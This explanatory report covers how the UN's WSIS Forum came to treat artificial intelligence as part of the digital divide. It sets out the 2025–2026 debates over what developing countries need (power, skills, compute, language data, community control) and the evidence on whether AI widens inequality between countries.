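# The WSIS Forum and the AI divide: AI capacity-building for developing countries

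## How the WSIS Forum came to treat AI as part of the digital divide

The WSIS Forum is an annual United Nations meeting in Geneva about digital technology and development. It follows up the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The summit's main concern was the digital divide, the gap between people and countries with access to information and communication technologies (ICTs) and those without. Forum participants have since extended the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). They use "AI divide" to mean the gap between and within countries in the means to use, adapt, build and govern AI, and "capacity-building" to mean strengthening the skills, institutions and resources that let a country act for itself.

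### What the summit agreed

The summit originated at a 1998 conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it in 2001, according to the timeline in ITU's *Final Briefing of the Open Consultation Process* (2026). In Geneva, governments adopted a declaration of principles and a plan. WSIS's *Plan of Action* (2003) contains ten targets for 2015, most of which concern connecting places such as villages, schools, research centres, libraries, hospitals and government offices. Another target was to bring ICTs within reach of more than half the world's people. Only two went much beyond access: adapting school curricula to the information society and helping all the world's languages find a place online.

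The plan groups its measures under eleven "action lines", C1 to C11. C2 is infrastructure, C4 is capacity-building, and C6 is the legal and regulatory environment. C7, on applications, splits into eight fields such as e-health and e-agriculture, so practitioners often count eighteen lines. Each action line is a heading with a list of recommended steps, not a programme or a fund. One or more UN agencies look after each line, with ITU alone responsible for C2 and four agencies sharing C4. Governments proposed those assignments in WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), where they also agreed that follow-up should not require new operational bodies and that each agency should work within its existing resources.

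*The World Summit on the Information Society*, from the civil society network the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), reports that many governments, especially in the Global South, have found the framework valuable for organising their digital policies. Its writer was also lead author on the UN's twenty-year review report. It also notes that the framework predates social media, cloud computing and the present preoccupation with AI. The closest the 2003 plan comes to AI is under C8, on cultural and linguistic diversity, which lists machine translation among technologies worth developing. But the drafters described the plan as "an evolving platform", which later made it easy to add subjects without reopening the text.

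### How the Forum works and what standing its outcomes have

ITU and the Swiss government host the Forum. ITU organises it with three other UN bodies: UNESCO (the education, science and culture agency), the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD). The Forum grew out of a cluster of follow-up meetings that began in 2006.

Much of the programme comes from outside the UN. ITU opens a consultation months before the meeting, in which governments, companies, universities, technical bodies and civil society groups can request sessions. The consultation for the July 2025 meeting began in November 2024 and drew more than 200 submissions, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025 Outcome Document* (2025). For 2026, ITU counted more than 700 contributions and inputs. Sponsors also get speaking time. The 2025 programme had keynotes by Malaysia as "platinum partner"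 and by Saudi Arabia and South Africa as "gold partners". The agenda is therefore decent evidence of what organisations able to come to Geneva want to talk about, but much weaker evidence of what governments have agreed.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly finished its twenty-year review of the summit and adopted resolution 80/173, usually called the WSIS+20 resolution. In the resolution, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), member states described the Forum as a platform for sharing information and best practice, dialogue and building networks, and asked for it to continue every year. The Forum does not negotiate, and formal review of progress belongs to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) and the Assembly.

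Whoever ran a WSIS Forum session writes its summary, and ITU compiles the results under a disclaimer that it "does not hold any responsibility" for what organisers submit. In 2026 organisers filled in a standard form. The form for *Business Perspectives on Furthering the Outcomes of the WSIS+20 Review* (2026), from ICC BASIS, a business group within the International Chamber of Commerce, asks for five to eight bullet points on the main issues. ITU's *High-Level Track Facilitators Session Summaries* (2026) names the moderator who wrote each account of the "Leaders TalkX" panels, where ministers and other senior figures speak. A line such as "participants agreed" is therefore one person's or one organisation's impression of the discussion. The record is also incomplete. For ITU's own 2025 session on blueprints for building digital skills, the compilation gives only a time and a link.

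An example from 2025 shows the limits. The Internet Society of China and a Latin American AI group, Estrategia Latino-Americana de Inteligencia Artificial, held a session called "AI for Digital Inclusive Development". Their report announced the launch of a proposed "AI Risk Nutrition Label System". It also recommended that the UN review adopt "Digital Hermeneutic Justice" as a core principle, by which they meant that people need shared ways to interpret AI systems as well as access to them. Neither the label system nor the principle appears in the AI paragraphs that the General Assembly adopted five months later.

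### The connectivity baseline

The older divide has narrowed a great deal and is still very wide. Drawing on ITU's statistics, the UN General Assembly put Internet use at just over 15 per cent of the world's population in 2005 and 74 per cent in 2025. In high-income countries the figure is 94 per cent and in low-income countries 23 per cent, with some countries below 20. Almost 85 per cent of people in urban areas are online, against 58 per cent in rural ones, and almost 77 per cent of men against 71 per cent of women. (Elsewhere in the same resolution a third of humanity has no Internet access, which is hard to square with 74 per cent using it. A 2026 panel summary in ITU's collection has 2.2 billion people offline, which fits the 74 per cent much better.)

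The resolution also states that more than 93 per cent of people live within reach of a 4G mobile signal. Since 74 per cent use the Internet, at least 19 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of a signal but does not use the Internet. The Assembly attributes this to cost, a shortage of content in local languages, and low digital skills. By 2025, then, the digital divide was already due in large part to causes other than a lack of cables and masts. This made it fairly easy to discuss AI in the same terms, since access to a chatbot does not mean that a country can do anything with the underlying technology.

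### How AI entered the programme

AI had come up at the Forum before 2025. When the agencies responsible for the action lines met there that July, they listed AI, online safety and platform accountability among the priorities that had emerged since the lines were drawn up. AI's place on the UN's wider agenda can be dated more firmly to September 2024, when the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. According to APC, the Compact took up AI and data management, which the summit had not fully discussed. The UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), which coordinates the agencies' work on WSIS, then prepared a matrix matching the Compact's commitments to existing WSIS structures. The matrix gave the Compact's AI commitments a route into the WSIS framework, which had none of its own.

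South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, chaired the High-Level Event of 7 to 11 July 2025, that year's edition of the Forum. By then AI featured widely in the programme, and more than thirty session titles in ITU's contents list mention it. Most of these sessions are about applications or ethics, including AI in health, journalism and monitoring sand movement. Only a handful are about which countries have the means to build or adapt the technology.

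The most relevant of these was "Developing capacities for bottom-up AI in the Global South", which the training and research organisation DiploFoundation ran on 10 July with Kenya's mission in Geneva, Microsoft and IT for Change, an Indian non-governmental organisation. Speakers favoured small models that run locally and do specific tasks, such as supporting existing farming practice. They disagreed about whether a country should fix its electricity and Internet connections before it spends on AI or do both at once. Some argued that unreliable power, scattered data and weak schooling come from gaps in policy and not just from lack of money. One takeaway in the organisers' report is that countries could do both at once, because waiting for perfect infrastructure would delay useful applications. But the report also lists this choice as a question for further exploration, which suggests that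 the participants had not settled it.

That afternoon the International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, held "Global adoption, global progress: Managing the challenges of AI inclusion". Its speakers put more weight on connectivity as a precondition for benefiting from AI. They also asked for datasets that reflect local languages, training at scale and, as one would expect from business, less fragmented regulation. Still, the session overlapped considerably with DiploFoundation's, and both reports cover infrastructure, data, skills and policy rather than chips alone. A day earlier, at its session on workers and AI, the International Labour Organization had announced that it was joining the AI Skills Coalition and had introduced an AI masterclass.

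The action line agencies recommended a comprehensive review of the action lines, and participants in another session argued for a new line on "PeaceTech". In December, the UN General Assembly instead reaffirmed the existing lines and asked the agencies for implementation road maps, with possible targets and indicators, by 2027. It also gave AI a short section of its own, with a commitment to help bridge "artificial intelligence divides", but did not create an action line for it.

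### The 2026 Forum

The first Forum after the review took place from 6 to 10 July 2026, with two days at ITU's headquarters and three at the Palexpo exhibition centre. Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hendy, chaired it. It was one of three events in what the organisers called Geneva Digital Week, along with the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was new that year, and the AI for Good Global Summit. Participants in the Forum compare practice across all of digital development. At the Dialogue, governments and others discuss how to govern AI, while the Summit is an ITU event about putting AI to use. The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July and drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

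Attendance figures for the Forum alone are harder to find. ITU's *Highlights and Outcomes* (2026) gives a combined total of 12,000 participants from 177 countries for all three events. Registration for the Forum was free and open to everyone, but a Forum badge gave free entry to AI for Good only to certain groups, including government delegations, UN staff and up to two people from each listed non-governmental organisation.

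*Chair's Summary for the WSIS 2026 Forum* (Hendy, 2026), presented at the closing session, listed closing the AI divide under the second of five main messages, directly after digital inclusion. AI was less prominent among the projects submitted to the Forum's annual prize competition than in the speeches. Of 1,595 entries in 2026, ITU counted 301 that used AI or machine learning, fewer than one in five, compared with 436 that used satellite communications and 587 in cybersecurity and digital identity.

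### The layers of the AI divide

Speakers at the Forum use "AI divide" to mean several different shortages. The table below matches these shortages to action lines and lists the agencies that WSIS proposed for each line in 2005. No official document makes these matches, so they are based on an interpretation of the 2003 wording.

| Layer | Closest action line | What the 2003 plan offers | Agencies |
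|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and connectivity | C2, infrastructure | Broadband, satellite links, universal access policies | ITU |
| Compute: chips, data centres and cloud services | C2, with e-science under C7 | Network capacity, fast connections for universities | ITU; for e-science also UNESCO and UNCTAD |
| Data and languages | C3, access to knowledge, and C8, linguistic diversity | Public-domain information, open-source software, local-language content and software | ITU and UNESCO for C3; UNESCO for C8 |
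| Skills | C4, capacity-building | Digital literacy, teacher training, a "critical mass" of ICT professionals | UNDP, UNESCO, ITU, UNCTAD |
| Institutions | C6, enabling environment, with C1 on national strategies | Laws, regulation, national e-strategies | ITU, UNDP, UNCTAD, UN regional commissions |

The WSIS action lines fit AI skills and institutions well. Under action line C6 of the *Plan of Action*, for example, governments undertook to create a "trustworthy, transparent and non-discriminatory" legal and policy environment, and a regulator drafting AI rules today could start from the same sentence. The action lines also fit data and languages reasonably well, though the drafters were thinking of material for people to read rather than for training models.

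The framework's original text gives the least guidance on the two lowest and most expensive technical layers in the table, electricity and computing power. C2 mentions neither, although speakers in 2025 named reliable power as a basic obstacle and Mozambique raised access to it again in 2026. In 2003 the scarce resource was a connection, and people who had one needed only a cheap computer to take part. Training a large AI model requires data centres full of specialised chips, which broadband does not provide. An agency can interpret C2 broadly enough to cover computing power, and the resolution's AI section does mention it.

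Discussions of which countries are furthest behind regularly refer to two groups, least developed countries (LDCs) and small island developing States (SIDS). LDCs are low-income countries that the UN lists because they also have weak health and education and fragile economies. The UN recognises SIDS as a group because of their small size, remoteness and exposure to shocks such as storms. Not all SIDS are poor, and some countries, including Haiti and Comoros, belong to both groups.

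At Tunis, governments had already recognised that small islands and remote areas present "unique technological and market challenges", and that least developed countries (LDCs) and small island developing states (SIDS) need better coordinated assistance, partly because dealing with many separate donors strains a small administration. Both points also apply to AI. An island state has few customers over whom to spread the cost of a data centre or an undersea cable, and a ministry with a handful of technical staff cannot easily evaluate AI systems, write rules for them and attend several meetings in Geneva in the same week. In 2025 the UN General Assembly acknowledged that financial, technical and institutional constraints keep many developing countries from participating fully in digital policy-making. Its list of countries that deserve particular attention covers most of the developing world,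 since it also includes African, landlocked and middle-income countries and those in or emerging from conflict.

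## What participants say developing countries need

Almost everyone who spoke about AI at the 2026 Forum agreed that developing countries need more than Internet connections, but they disagreed about what to pay for next and how much of the technology a country has to control. Their proposals fall roughly into four positions: build the foundations first, adopt and adapt what others have made, own the means to shape AI, or put communities in charge. No speaker used these labels, and some countries fit two of them.

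Most of the national examples come from the twelve Leaders TalkX panels. Each panel had a half-hour slot, and one had eight speakers, so the moderators' accounts that ITU published tend to give one or two points per country. Those points are often about what a government has achieved rather than what it lacks.

### Foundations first

Mozambique's speaker argued that closing the digital divide means giving every citizen the chance to take part fully in the digital economy. The speaker said this requires dependable infrastructure, including electricity and broadband, and people who adopt digital services.

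Tanzania's speaker, on the same panel, gave the most concrete example of building networks. The government and private operators had put up 2,352 telecommunications towers in 2,006 wards (local administrative areas), covering about 32 million people, close to half the population, in places that previously had no service. That figure appears to count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they are online, so ITU's summary probably overstates the result when it describes these people as having joined the digital economy.

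Nyombi Thembo of the Uganda Communications Commission stressed the need for skills, which he said women, people with disabilities and small businesses still lack even as digital technology becomes harder to do without. His commission runs a universal service fund, which is money, usually raised from telecoms operators, that pays for services in places commercial providers neglect. It has expanded computer access in schools, trained teachers, taught digital skills to women and small firms, and supported programmes for farmers.

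The best argument for this order of spending is that power lines, towers and trained teachers will be useful whatever happens in AI, while a data centre is not much use without reliable power. Some civil society groups also worry that governments are embracing AI too soon. Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights organisation, ran a session on the gap between official enthusiasm for AI and people's access to the Internet. The session description in ITU's *Agenda and Programme* (2026) lists patchy connectivity and high prices as major barriers across the Global South.

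Speakers on another panel argued that AI can make up for some missing foundations, because it can adapt to people who cannot read well or do not speak a major language. A farmer could photograph a diseased crop and get a diagnosis in a local language, and an elderly person could use a public service by talking to it. If so, a strict sequence that makes everyone learn basic skills first would hold back the people with the most to gain. But the farmer still needs a charged phone, a signal and a model that handles the language, so the example weakens the case for putting literacy before AI much more than the case for putting power and networks before it.

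### Adopting and adapting

Oman's speaker argued that emerging economies do not need to compete with the companies building the most advanced models. The speaker expected much of the value from AI to come from infrastructure, energy, data, skills, applications, regulation and trust, and said a country can specialise in whichever suits it. Oman has energy and a useful location, so it is expanding data centres and cloud services, promoting AI in government and industry, and trying to develop local talent and technology companies.

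Nele Leosk, drawing on Estonia's experience, said that most countries buy and use emerging technologies rather than produce them, so they need to choose tools that fit their circumstances and to have the rules and institutions to run them. She expected future divides to depend on the quality of a country's data, its digital identity systems, the ability of its computer systems to exchange information, and the capacity of its institutions.

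Governments can act on this position through procurement, since teaching procurement staff to write good contracts costs much less than training a model. The gender equality group Women at the Table, with the University of Cambridge and other partners, held a session on the point that governments mostly buy AI rather than build it. Officials therefore secure rights and transparency, or fail to, in the purchase contract.

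Lithuania's government presented the country as proof that a small economy can adopt AI quickly. ITU's *Leaders TalkX* (2026), the advance listing for the panel, names Vice-Minister Darius Zailskas as the government's speaker. The government said it began with data infrastructure, merging 99 of its server rooms into centralised data centres, which cut running costs by 30 per cent and energy use by up to 60 per cent, and opening more than 2,600 government datasets. The share of businesses using AI rose from 4.5 per cent in 2021 to 21.3 per cent in 2025.

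It is hard to know how much the server rooms contributed to that rise. ChatGPT was released midway through the period, and business use of AI also grew in many countries that had done nothing similar. The measure also counts firms that use AI, which is weak evidence of whether they could adapt it or do without a particular supplier.

Transferring the experience to a poor country is even harder. Lithuania is a high-income member of the European Union, with nearly universal electricity, access to EU funds and a ready-made AI law to implement. It also had 99 server rooms to merge, a source of savings that a government with few server rooms lacks. Poor countries could probably still follow the same order of work within government, which is to organize records, publish the useful ones and get ministries' systems to exchange data before buying more advanced technology. Little of this requires a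 large market or a national supercomputer.

Lithuania and Oman made the best case for not competing at the frontier, but both want to go beyond adoption and depend much less on frontier developers. Lithuania plans a €130 million AI supercomputing facility and is putting €25 million, or about €9 per inhabitant, into Lithuanian-language AI resources. Oman's under-secretary for communications, Ali Al Shidhani, described plans for green AI infrastructure and "sovereign AI capabilities" while in Geneva for the UN's AI governance meeting, according to Oman Observer's *Triple-hub Digital Triangle to anchor Oman's AI ecosystem*.

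### Owning the means to shape AI

Kenya's speaker, listed in advance as Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, went further than anyone else on the panels in treating AI as national infrastructure. Kenya has a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. The speaker argued that the divide now goes well beyond connectivity and price, and includes gaps in safety and local-language resources. The prerequisites the speaker listed for responsible adoption included affordable compute, secure cloud services, digital public infrastructure (shared systems for things like identity and payments) and "AI-ready" data, meaning records clean and consistent enough for AI systems to use. The speaker also raised data centres' energy and water use and electronic waste.

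Sri Lanka shows why buying a finished product may not be enough. Hans Wijayasuriya said the country works in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and that language determines who benefits from each new technology. He asked for investment in local-language datasets and in foundation models (the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular uses) that represent those languages. The economic reason, according to the panel's summary, is that markets will favour languages with more commercial value. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language barriers, said AI poorly represents the languages and local conditions of up to 4 billion people.

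The strongest argument for ownership is that a government cannot buy a good Sinhala system if no company thinks one is worth making. Some countries may not need their own foundation model, though, because a public dataset that outside developers can use might solve much of the problem at a fraction of the cost.

Nandini Chami of IT for Change, who moderated the panel on AI policy and ethics and wrote its summary, described an "agency divide" between countries that can adapt AI to local needs, assess its risks, protect rights and keep some of the value for the public, and countries that only use it. Under the panel's proposals, richer countries would share money, technology and knowledge of how to design models, data systems and standards. Smaller economies would get connections to laboratories, open models, evaluation facilities and networks of skilled people. Governments would publish good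 national datasets and set up sandboxes, where developers test high-risk systems under a regulator's supervision before release.

Chami's summary does not attribute these points to individual speakers, and her own organisation campaigns on the same theme, so it is unclear how many panellists would have put it this way. The definition is still useful because it makes agency something one can check, for example by finding out whether a health ministry has people who can test a diagnostic system on local patients.

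Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi argued that people from the Global South should help set the agenda for rule-making and decide what counts as evidence, because consulting them after the main choices have been made is too late. The summary of her panel recommends funding research led from the Global South for this purpose.

### Community control

Several civil society groups wanted control to be held below the level of national government, because a government can own a data centre and still ignore the villages whose data it holds. WACC, a Christian organisation that campaigns for communication rights, held a session called "Access, Agency, Voice" with speakers from Tunisia, Mexico and ITU, according to its *Access, agency, voice* (2026). The organisers argued that many technological futures are possible and that rich countries will have to give up some control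 over how the world develops and deploys technology.

The proposals in WACC's *World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) Forum 2026* (2026) include investing in community-led digital systems, involving communities in design, protecting their right to govern their own technology, and creating funds to keep their projects going. Participants cited projects in Africa, Asia and Latin America as evidence that communities can run their own networks "with the necessary support". Their claim depends heavily on that support, and WACC gives no costs or survival rates for the projects.

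APC was more specific about where public money should go. Before the Forum, APC (2026) argued that market-led approaches are not enough. It asked for regulation and finance for community-centred connectivity, in which local people own or run a network, often where commercial operators see no profit. It also asked for more public investment in the people and institutions that build infrastructure, skills, content and services. In *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026), APC staff also objected to decisions being imposed on communities without their involvement.

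Most of this evidence concerns networks, and a village that can maintain a mast may not be able to maintain an AI system. The closest to an AI proposal was the small local model, which speakers had already favoured in 2025. According to Digital Watch's *AI that serves communities, not the other way round*, they wanted such models to draw on community media archives, and wanted unemployed young people to train to help farmers use them. Unlike a national supercomputer, this idea is small enough to try in one district.

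Community control can also conflict with national ownership of data. Lithuania is moving public-sector information into a central "State Data Lake". At a session on community data governance, Tech Global Institute, Paradigm Initiative and InternetLab objected to the assumption that either states or companies must govern data. An Indigenous community that wants to decide who uses recordings of its language may come into conflict with its own government as much as with a foreign company.

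### Who asked for compute

Fewer panel speakers came from the poorest countries and small islands than these debates might suggest. The table lists those whose country is named in the moderators' summaries, with the subject of each panel.

| Country | Panel subject | What the speaker requested or described |
|---|---|---|
| Mozambique (LDC) | Partnerships | Electricity, broadband, take-up of services |
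| Tanzania (LDC) | Partnerships | Towers in unserved areas |
| Uganda (LDC) | Skills | Training and access in schools |
| DR Congo (LDC) | International cooperation | Better-run universal service funds with more varied sources of money |
| Senegal (LDC) | Regulation | Data governance, fair sharing of value between network operators and global platforms |
| The Gambia (LDC) | Digital and AI partnerships | Delivery and accountability instead of more declarations |
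| Madagascar (LDC) | Access to knowledge | No individual statement in the summary |
| Micronesia (SIDS) | Regulation | Practical help for regulators, flexible rules, a voice |

Nearly all of these entries concern power, networks, skills, regulation or a say in decisions, and none contains a request for compute. The clearest call for affordable computing came from Kenya, which is neither an LDC nor a small island state.

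But this is weak evidence that LDCs do not want compute. A speaker on a skills panel will talk about skills, and the summary of the emerging technology panel, where Kenya's speaker raised computing, includes no LDC or SIDS speaker. The panel that included Madagascar listed "equitable access to computing" among its shared priorities, so Madagascar's speaker may well have supported it. Ministers and regulators also met in closed roundtables. In planning its parallel Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN included building capacity in high-performance computing in developing countries among the themes.

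LDC governments were interested in AI. Rwanda organised a session on building national AI institutions, and Tanzania one on AI in government services. Judging by the programme, both governments were more concerned with getting public bodies to use AI well than with acquiring hardware.

Micronesia's request differed most from the rest. Adam Caldwell of its telecommunications regulator argued that training for regulators has to cover how to carry out formal rules as well as the rules themselves. He wanted global frameworks to be flexible enough for small markets with limited resources, and he wanted such countries to have a say in writing them. A licensing or auditing regime designed for a country with several large operators and a specialist agency can cost more to run than it is worth in Micronesia, which has roughly 100,000 people. *The Differentiated Global South*, by Cai and Guan (2026)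 of Fudan University, also puts Pacific and Caribbean island states in a separate category. Caldwell's proposal is also cheap, since it mostly requires rule-makers to consult small regulators early and offer them a simpler way to comply.

### The Chinese-organised sessions

Chinese institutions organised or co-organised at least seven sessions in 2026, on subjects including education, accessibility, open-source software and self-driving vehicles. Two of the sessions, both on 7 July, dealt directly with digital and AI capacity in developing countries.

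A committee of the China Association for Science and Technology held the first, on what it called the "Intelligence Divide". In ITU's *Bridging the Intelligence Divide* (2026), the organisers define this as unequal capacity to understand, apply, innovate with and govern AI. They warn that countries without this capacity could lose both the economic benefits of AI and any influence over global rules, a concern close to Chami's agency divide.

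The main account of the event is Wang Lu's *“全球南方人工智能能力建设”边会关注弥合智能鸿沟* (2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The AI researcher Gong Ke and Zhang Xiao of China's Internet registry took part, with experts from Britain, Mexico and South Africa. They discussed governance and data suited to the Global South and how to deepen practical cooperation between China and Africa. Wang says the event displayed "Chinese wisdom" but mentions no sum of money, computing time or training places.

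The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a research institute under China's Internet regulator, ran the other session. Its *Strengthen Digital Capacity-Building to Create an Inclusive and Secure Digital-Intelligent Future* (2026) recommended open-source technology, technology transfer and AI models for "low-resource" languages, those with little digital material to train on. It also called for the UN to be the main platform for global digital governance. These proposals match much of what Kenya and Sri Lanka asked for, but they are addressed to the world at large and don't commit any particular country or organization to act.

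China offered more tangible help at the UN's 2025 Internet Governance Forum, where its representatives described AI training workshops for countries in the Global South, according to CADE's *Global South pushes for digital inclusion*.

### Where the positions part

A ministry with a fixed budget has to choose among the four positions, even though they are compatible in principle, and speakers meant different things by "foundations". Mozambique's speaker meant electricity and broadband, while Leosk and the Lithuanian government were thinking mainly of data, identity systems and institutions, in countries that already have reliable electricity. Kenya's speaker also wanted computing capacity included. Turkey's speaker suggested that universal service funds, which traditionally pay for coverage, also pay for digital literacy and local-language content. That would only partly solve the budget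 problem, because unless the funds grow, spending on training leaves less for towers.

Lithuania's language programme costs about a fifth as much as its planned supercomputing facility. For a country that already has tolerable power and networks, language data looks like the better early purchase, because foreign companies may never supply it and it stays useful when the models change. A country with dozens of languages would need a much bigger programme or have to decide which to leave out. It would probably also have to train or run its models on someone else's machines.

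The second dispute is over whether using foreign models builds capacity or dependence. Oman's case for adoption implies that use comes first, because officials and companies learn by applying AI to real problems and local firms can grow up around the applications. Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, make the opposing case in a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), an African technology policy organisation. They say US and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of AI data centre capacity, and they call the result neocolonial. A country that relies on foreign models can become very good at using AI while the supplier still sets the price, decides which languages to support and can withdraw the service.

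A hospital that uses a foreign diagnostic model may gain skilled staff but also lose the ability to work without the model. The important questions are whether the hospital keeps its own data, can test the model independently and could switch suppliers.

Bocar Ba, who heads the SAMENA Telecommunications Council, an association of telecoms operators, based his reply to the sovereignty argument on such conditions. ITU's *Leaders TalkX 12* (2026) lists him as a remote panellist at the last of the panels. He argued that no country can build every layer of the technology alone, so the aim should be "trusted interdependence". In his view, dependence weakens a country when others impose it or when it rests on a single supplier, but can strengthen a country that has chosen and diversified it. According to the panel's summary, this would require several partners, open systems that work together, local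 capability and respect for a government's freedom to set its own policy.

Ba's members have an obvious interest in governments staying open to outside technology and investment, but he is surely right that self-sufficiency is unrealistic for nearly everyone. The word "chosen" is the weak point in his argument, because a large market can make suppliers compete, while a small one may get only one serious offer. Maintaining two systems also costs more than maintaining one. If the coalitions' figure is about right, diversifying mostly means choosing between American and Chinese companies. Open models help somewhat, because a supplier cannot easily take back a model that a country has already downloaded, but the country still needs chips and electricity to run it.

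## Whether AI widens inequality between countries

The 2026 Forum's panel on access to knowledge heard arguments on both sides of this question. In ITU's published summary, the moderator listed as a challenge that market forces will favour commercially dominant languages and deepen the divide. She also listed "AI as an equalizer" as an opportunity, which is the idea behind the example of the farmer who photographs a diseased crop. Those who expect AI to widen the gap also point out that a handful of companies pay for most of the infrastructure.

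Both claims could be true, because they are partly about different questions: whether people in poor countries can get AI and do use it (access), how much they benefit when they do (gains), and whether the gap in average income between rich and poor countries is widening.

The main UN assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), comes from 40 experts on a body that the General Assembly set up in 2025. It describes separate steps from the technology to access, then adoption, diffusion and finally economic outcomes, and progress can stop at any step. A clinic whose nurses have a chatbot on their phones has access, but it benefits only if they change how they work, and national output rises only if thousands of workplaces do the same.

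The income gap between countries depends on what rich countries do with AI as well as what poor countries do. If AI raised output per person by 5 per cent in Ghana and 10 per cent in Germany, Ghanaians would be better off but further behind Germans. The gap could also narrow even if poor countries use AI less, because they could gain more from each use. Most of the evidence covers only who has AI, so it cannot show by itself what is happening to incomes.

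### Computing power and money

AI computing power and model development are concentrated in the United States and China. In 2025 the United States hosted 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 10 per cent, according to the United Nations panel. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and those elsewhere 13. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* puts the projected capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $775 billion for 2026, more than Argentina's annual output.

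The effect on poorer countries is less obvious. The location of a data centre affects who earns money from it and who can switch it off, but a teacher in Accra can use a model that runs in Virginia. Even among rich countries, those that own the most AI infrastructure are not always the heaviest users of AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1 per cent of working-age people using generative AI, and the United States 21st, with 31.3 per cent.

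The World Bank adds that concentration benefits everyone else, because countries can adapt models that others spent billions of dollars developing. The UN panel and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) raise the same concern as the civil society coalitions about dependence on foreign suppliers. That concern about power is serious, but a country could depend on foreign suppliers without falling behind in income, or the reverse.

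### Who uses AI

Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) give the most detailed figures by income group in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank working paper. They used website traffic estimates to calculate what share of each group's Internet users visited ChatGPT in a given month. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the other two are calculated from those by subtraction and division.

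| Country group | April 2024 | April 2025 | Points behind high-income countries | High-income share as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 17.27% | 24.28% | – | – |
| Upper-middle-income | 4.21% | 5.80% | 13.1, then 18.5 | 4.1, then 4.2 |
| Lower-middle-income | 3.92% | 4.67% | 13.4, then 19.6 | 4.4, then 5.2 |
| Low-income | 0.26% | 0.68% | 17.0, then 23.6 | 66, then 36 |

The share of Internet users on ChatGPT grew by 161 per cent in low-income countries and 41 per cent in high-income ones. The ratio of the high-income share to the low-income share therefore nearly halved, from 66:1 to 36:1. But the share rose by less than half a percentage point in low-income countries and by seven points in high-income ones, so the absolute gap grew by more than a third. Low-income countries would have needed to raise their share about 28-fold in a year to keep that gap from growing.

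People can cite the ratio to argue that AI is equalising, or the gap in points to argue the opposite. Both figures are accurate, but either can mislead. Growth from near zero looks large as a ratio, while the gap in points tends to widen early in the spread of almost any technology, even one that everyone eventually uses.

The middle-income rows matter more because far more people live in those countries, and there the gap widened on both measures. The low-income row is based on only about 700,000 users. Fewer than a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so the gap across whole populations is much wider than in the table, at something like 150 to 1. Estimates for low-income countries are also shaky. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a data page that cites the same working paper, puts visits per Internet user nearly 50 times higher in high-income than in low-income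 countries in May 2025, while the paper's own table for April works out at about 24 times.

Microsoft has newer estimates, based on anonymised data on the use of its products and adjusted for differences in device access. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, AI use rose from 22.9 to 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North and from 13.1 to 15.4 per cent in the Global South. The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points, and the ratio also rose very slightly. These estimates put use in the North at less than twice that in the South, compared with four or five times in the ChatGPT data. Website traffic misses much of the use through apps and other software, so it may understate AI use where most people go online by phone.

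There is some good evidence of fast adoption. Twelve of the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest after June 2025 are in Asia, including Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos as well as South Korea and Japan. A World Bank blog post, summarising work by Chatterji and colleagues on ChatGPT's users up to July 2025, reports relatively faster growth in low- and middle-income countries. According to the World Bank's 2026 report, adoption by firms in developing countries also matches the American rate, though the gaps are wider for complex uses and between small and large firms.

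The Bank often contrasts the steam engine, which took 80 years to reach lower-income countries, with ChatGPT, which in 2023, within six months of its launch, was getting half its traffic from middle-income countries. By April 2025, however, their share had slipped to about 43 per cent, according to figures from Liu and colleagues, because use in rich countries had grown faster.

### Languages, prices and open models

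Microsoft attributes part of Asia's growth to models that handle local languages better. On a standard test of general knowledge, an early ChatGPT model scored about 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, and its successor GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87 per cent in Japanese and 85 per cent in English.

This is encouraging for Japan, but those who blame markets would expect roughly the same result, since Japanese speakers are numerous and rich and have put an enormous amount of text online. A more relevant test uses the same questions in 14 languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Scores have risen, but Microsoft charts only the combined result, which could hide a weak score in Yoruba. An exam also does not show whether a model can understand a farmer speaking a rural dialect over a bad phone line.

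The situation is much worse beyond those 14. The UN panel reports an estimate that just over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have the digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI. It also notes that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, countries where such languages dominate, like Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for income and Internet access. Laos has since become one of the countries where AI use is growing fastest, so a language disadvantage evidently doesn't prevent rapid growth from a low base.

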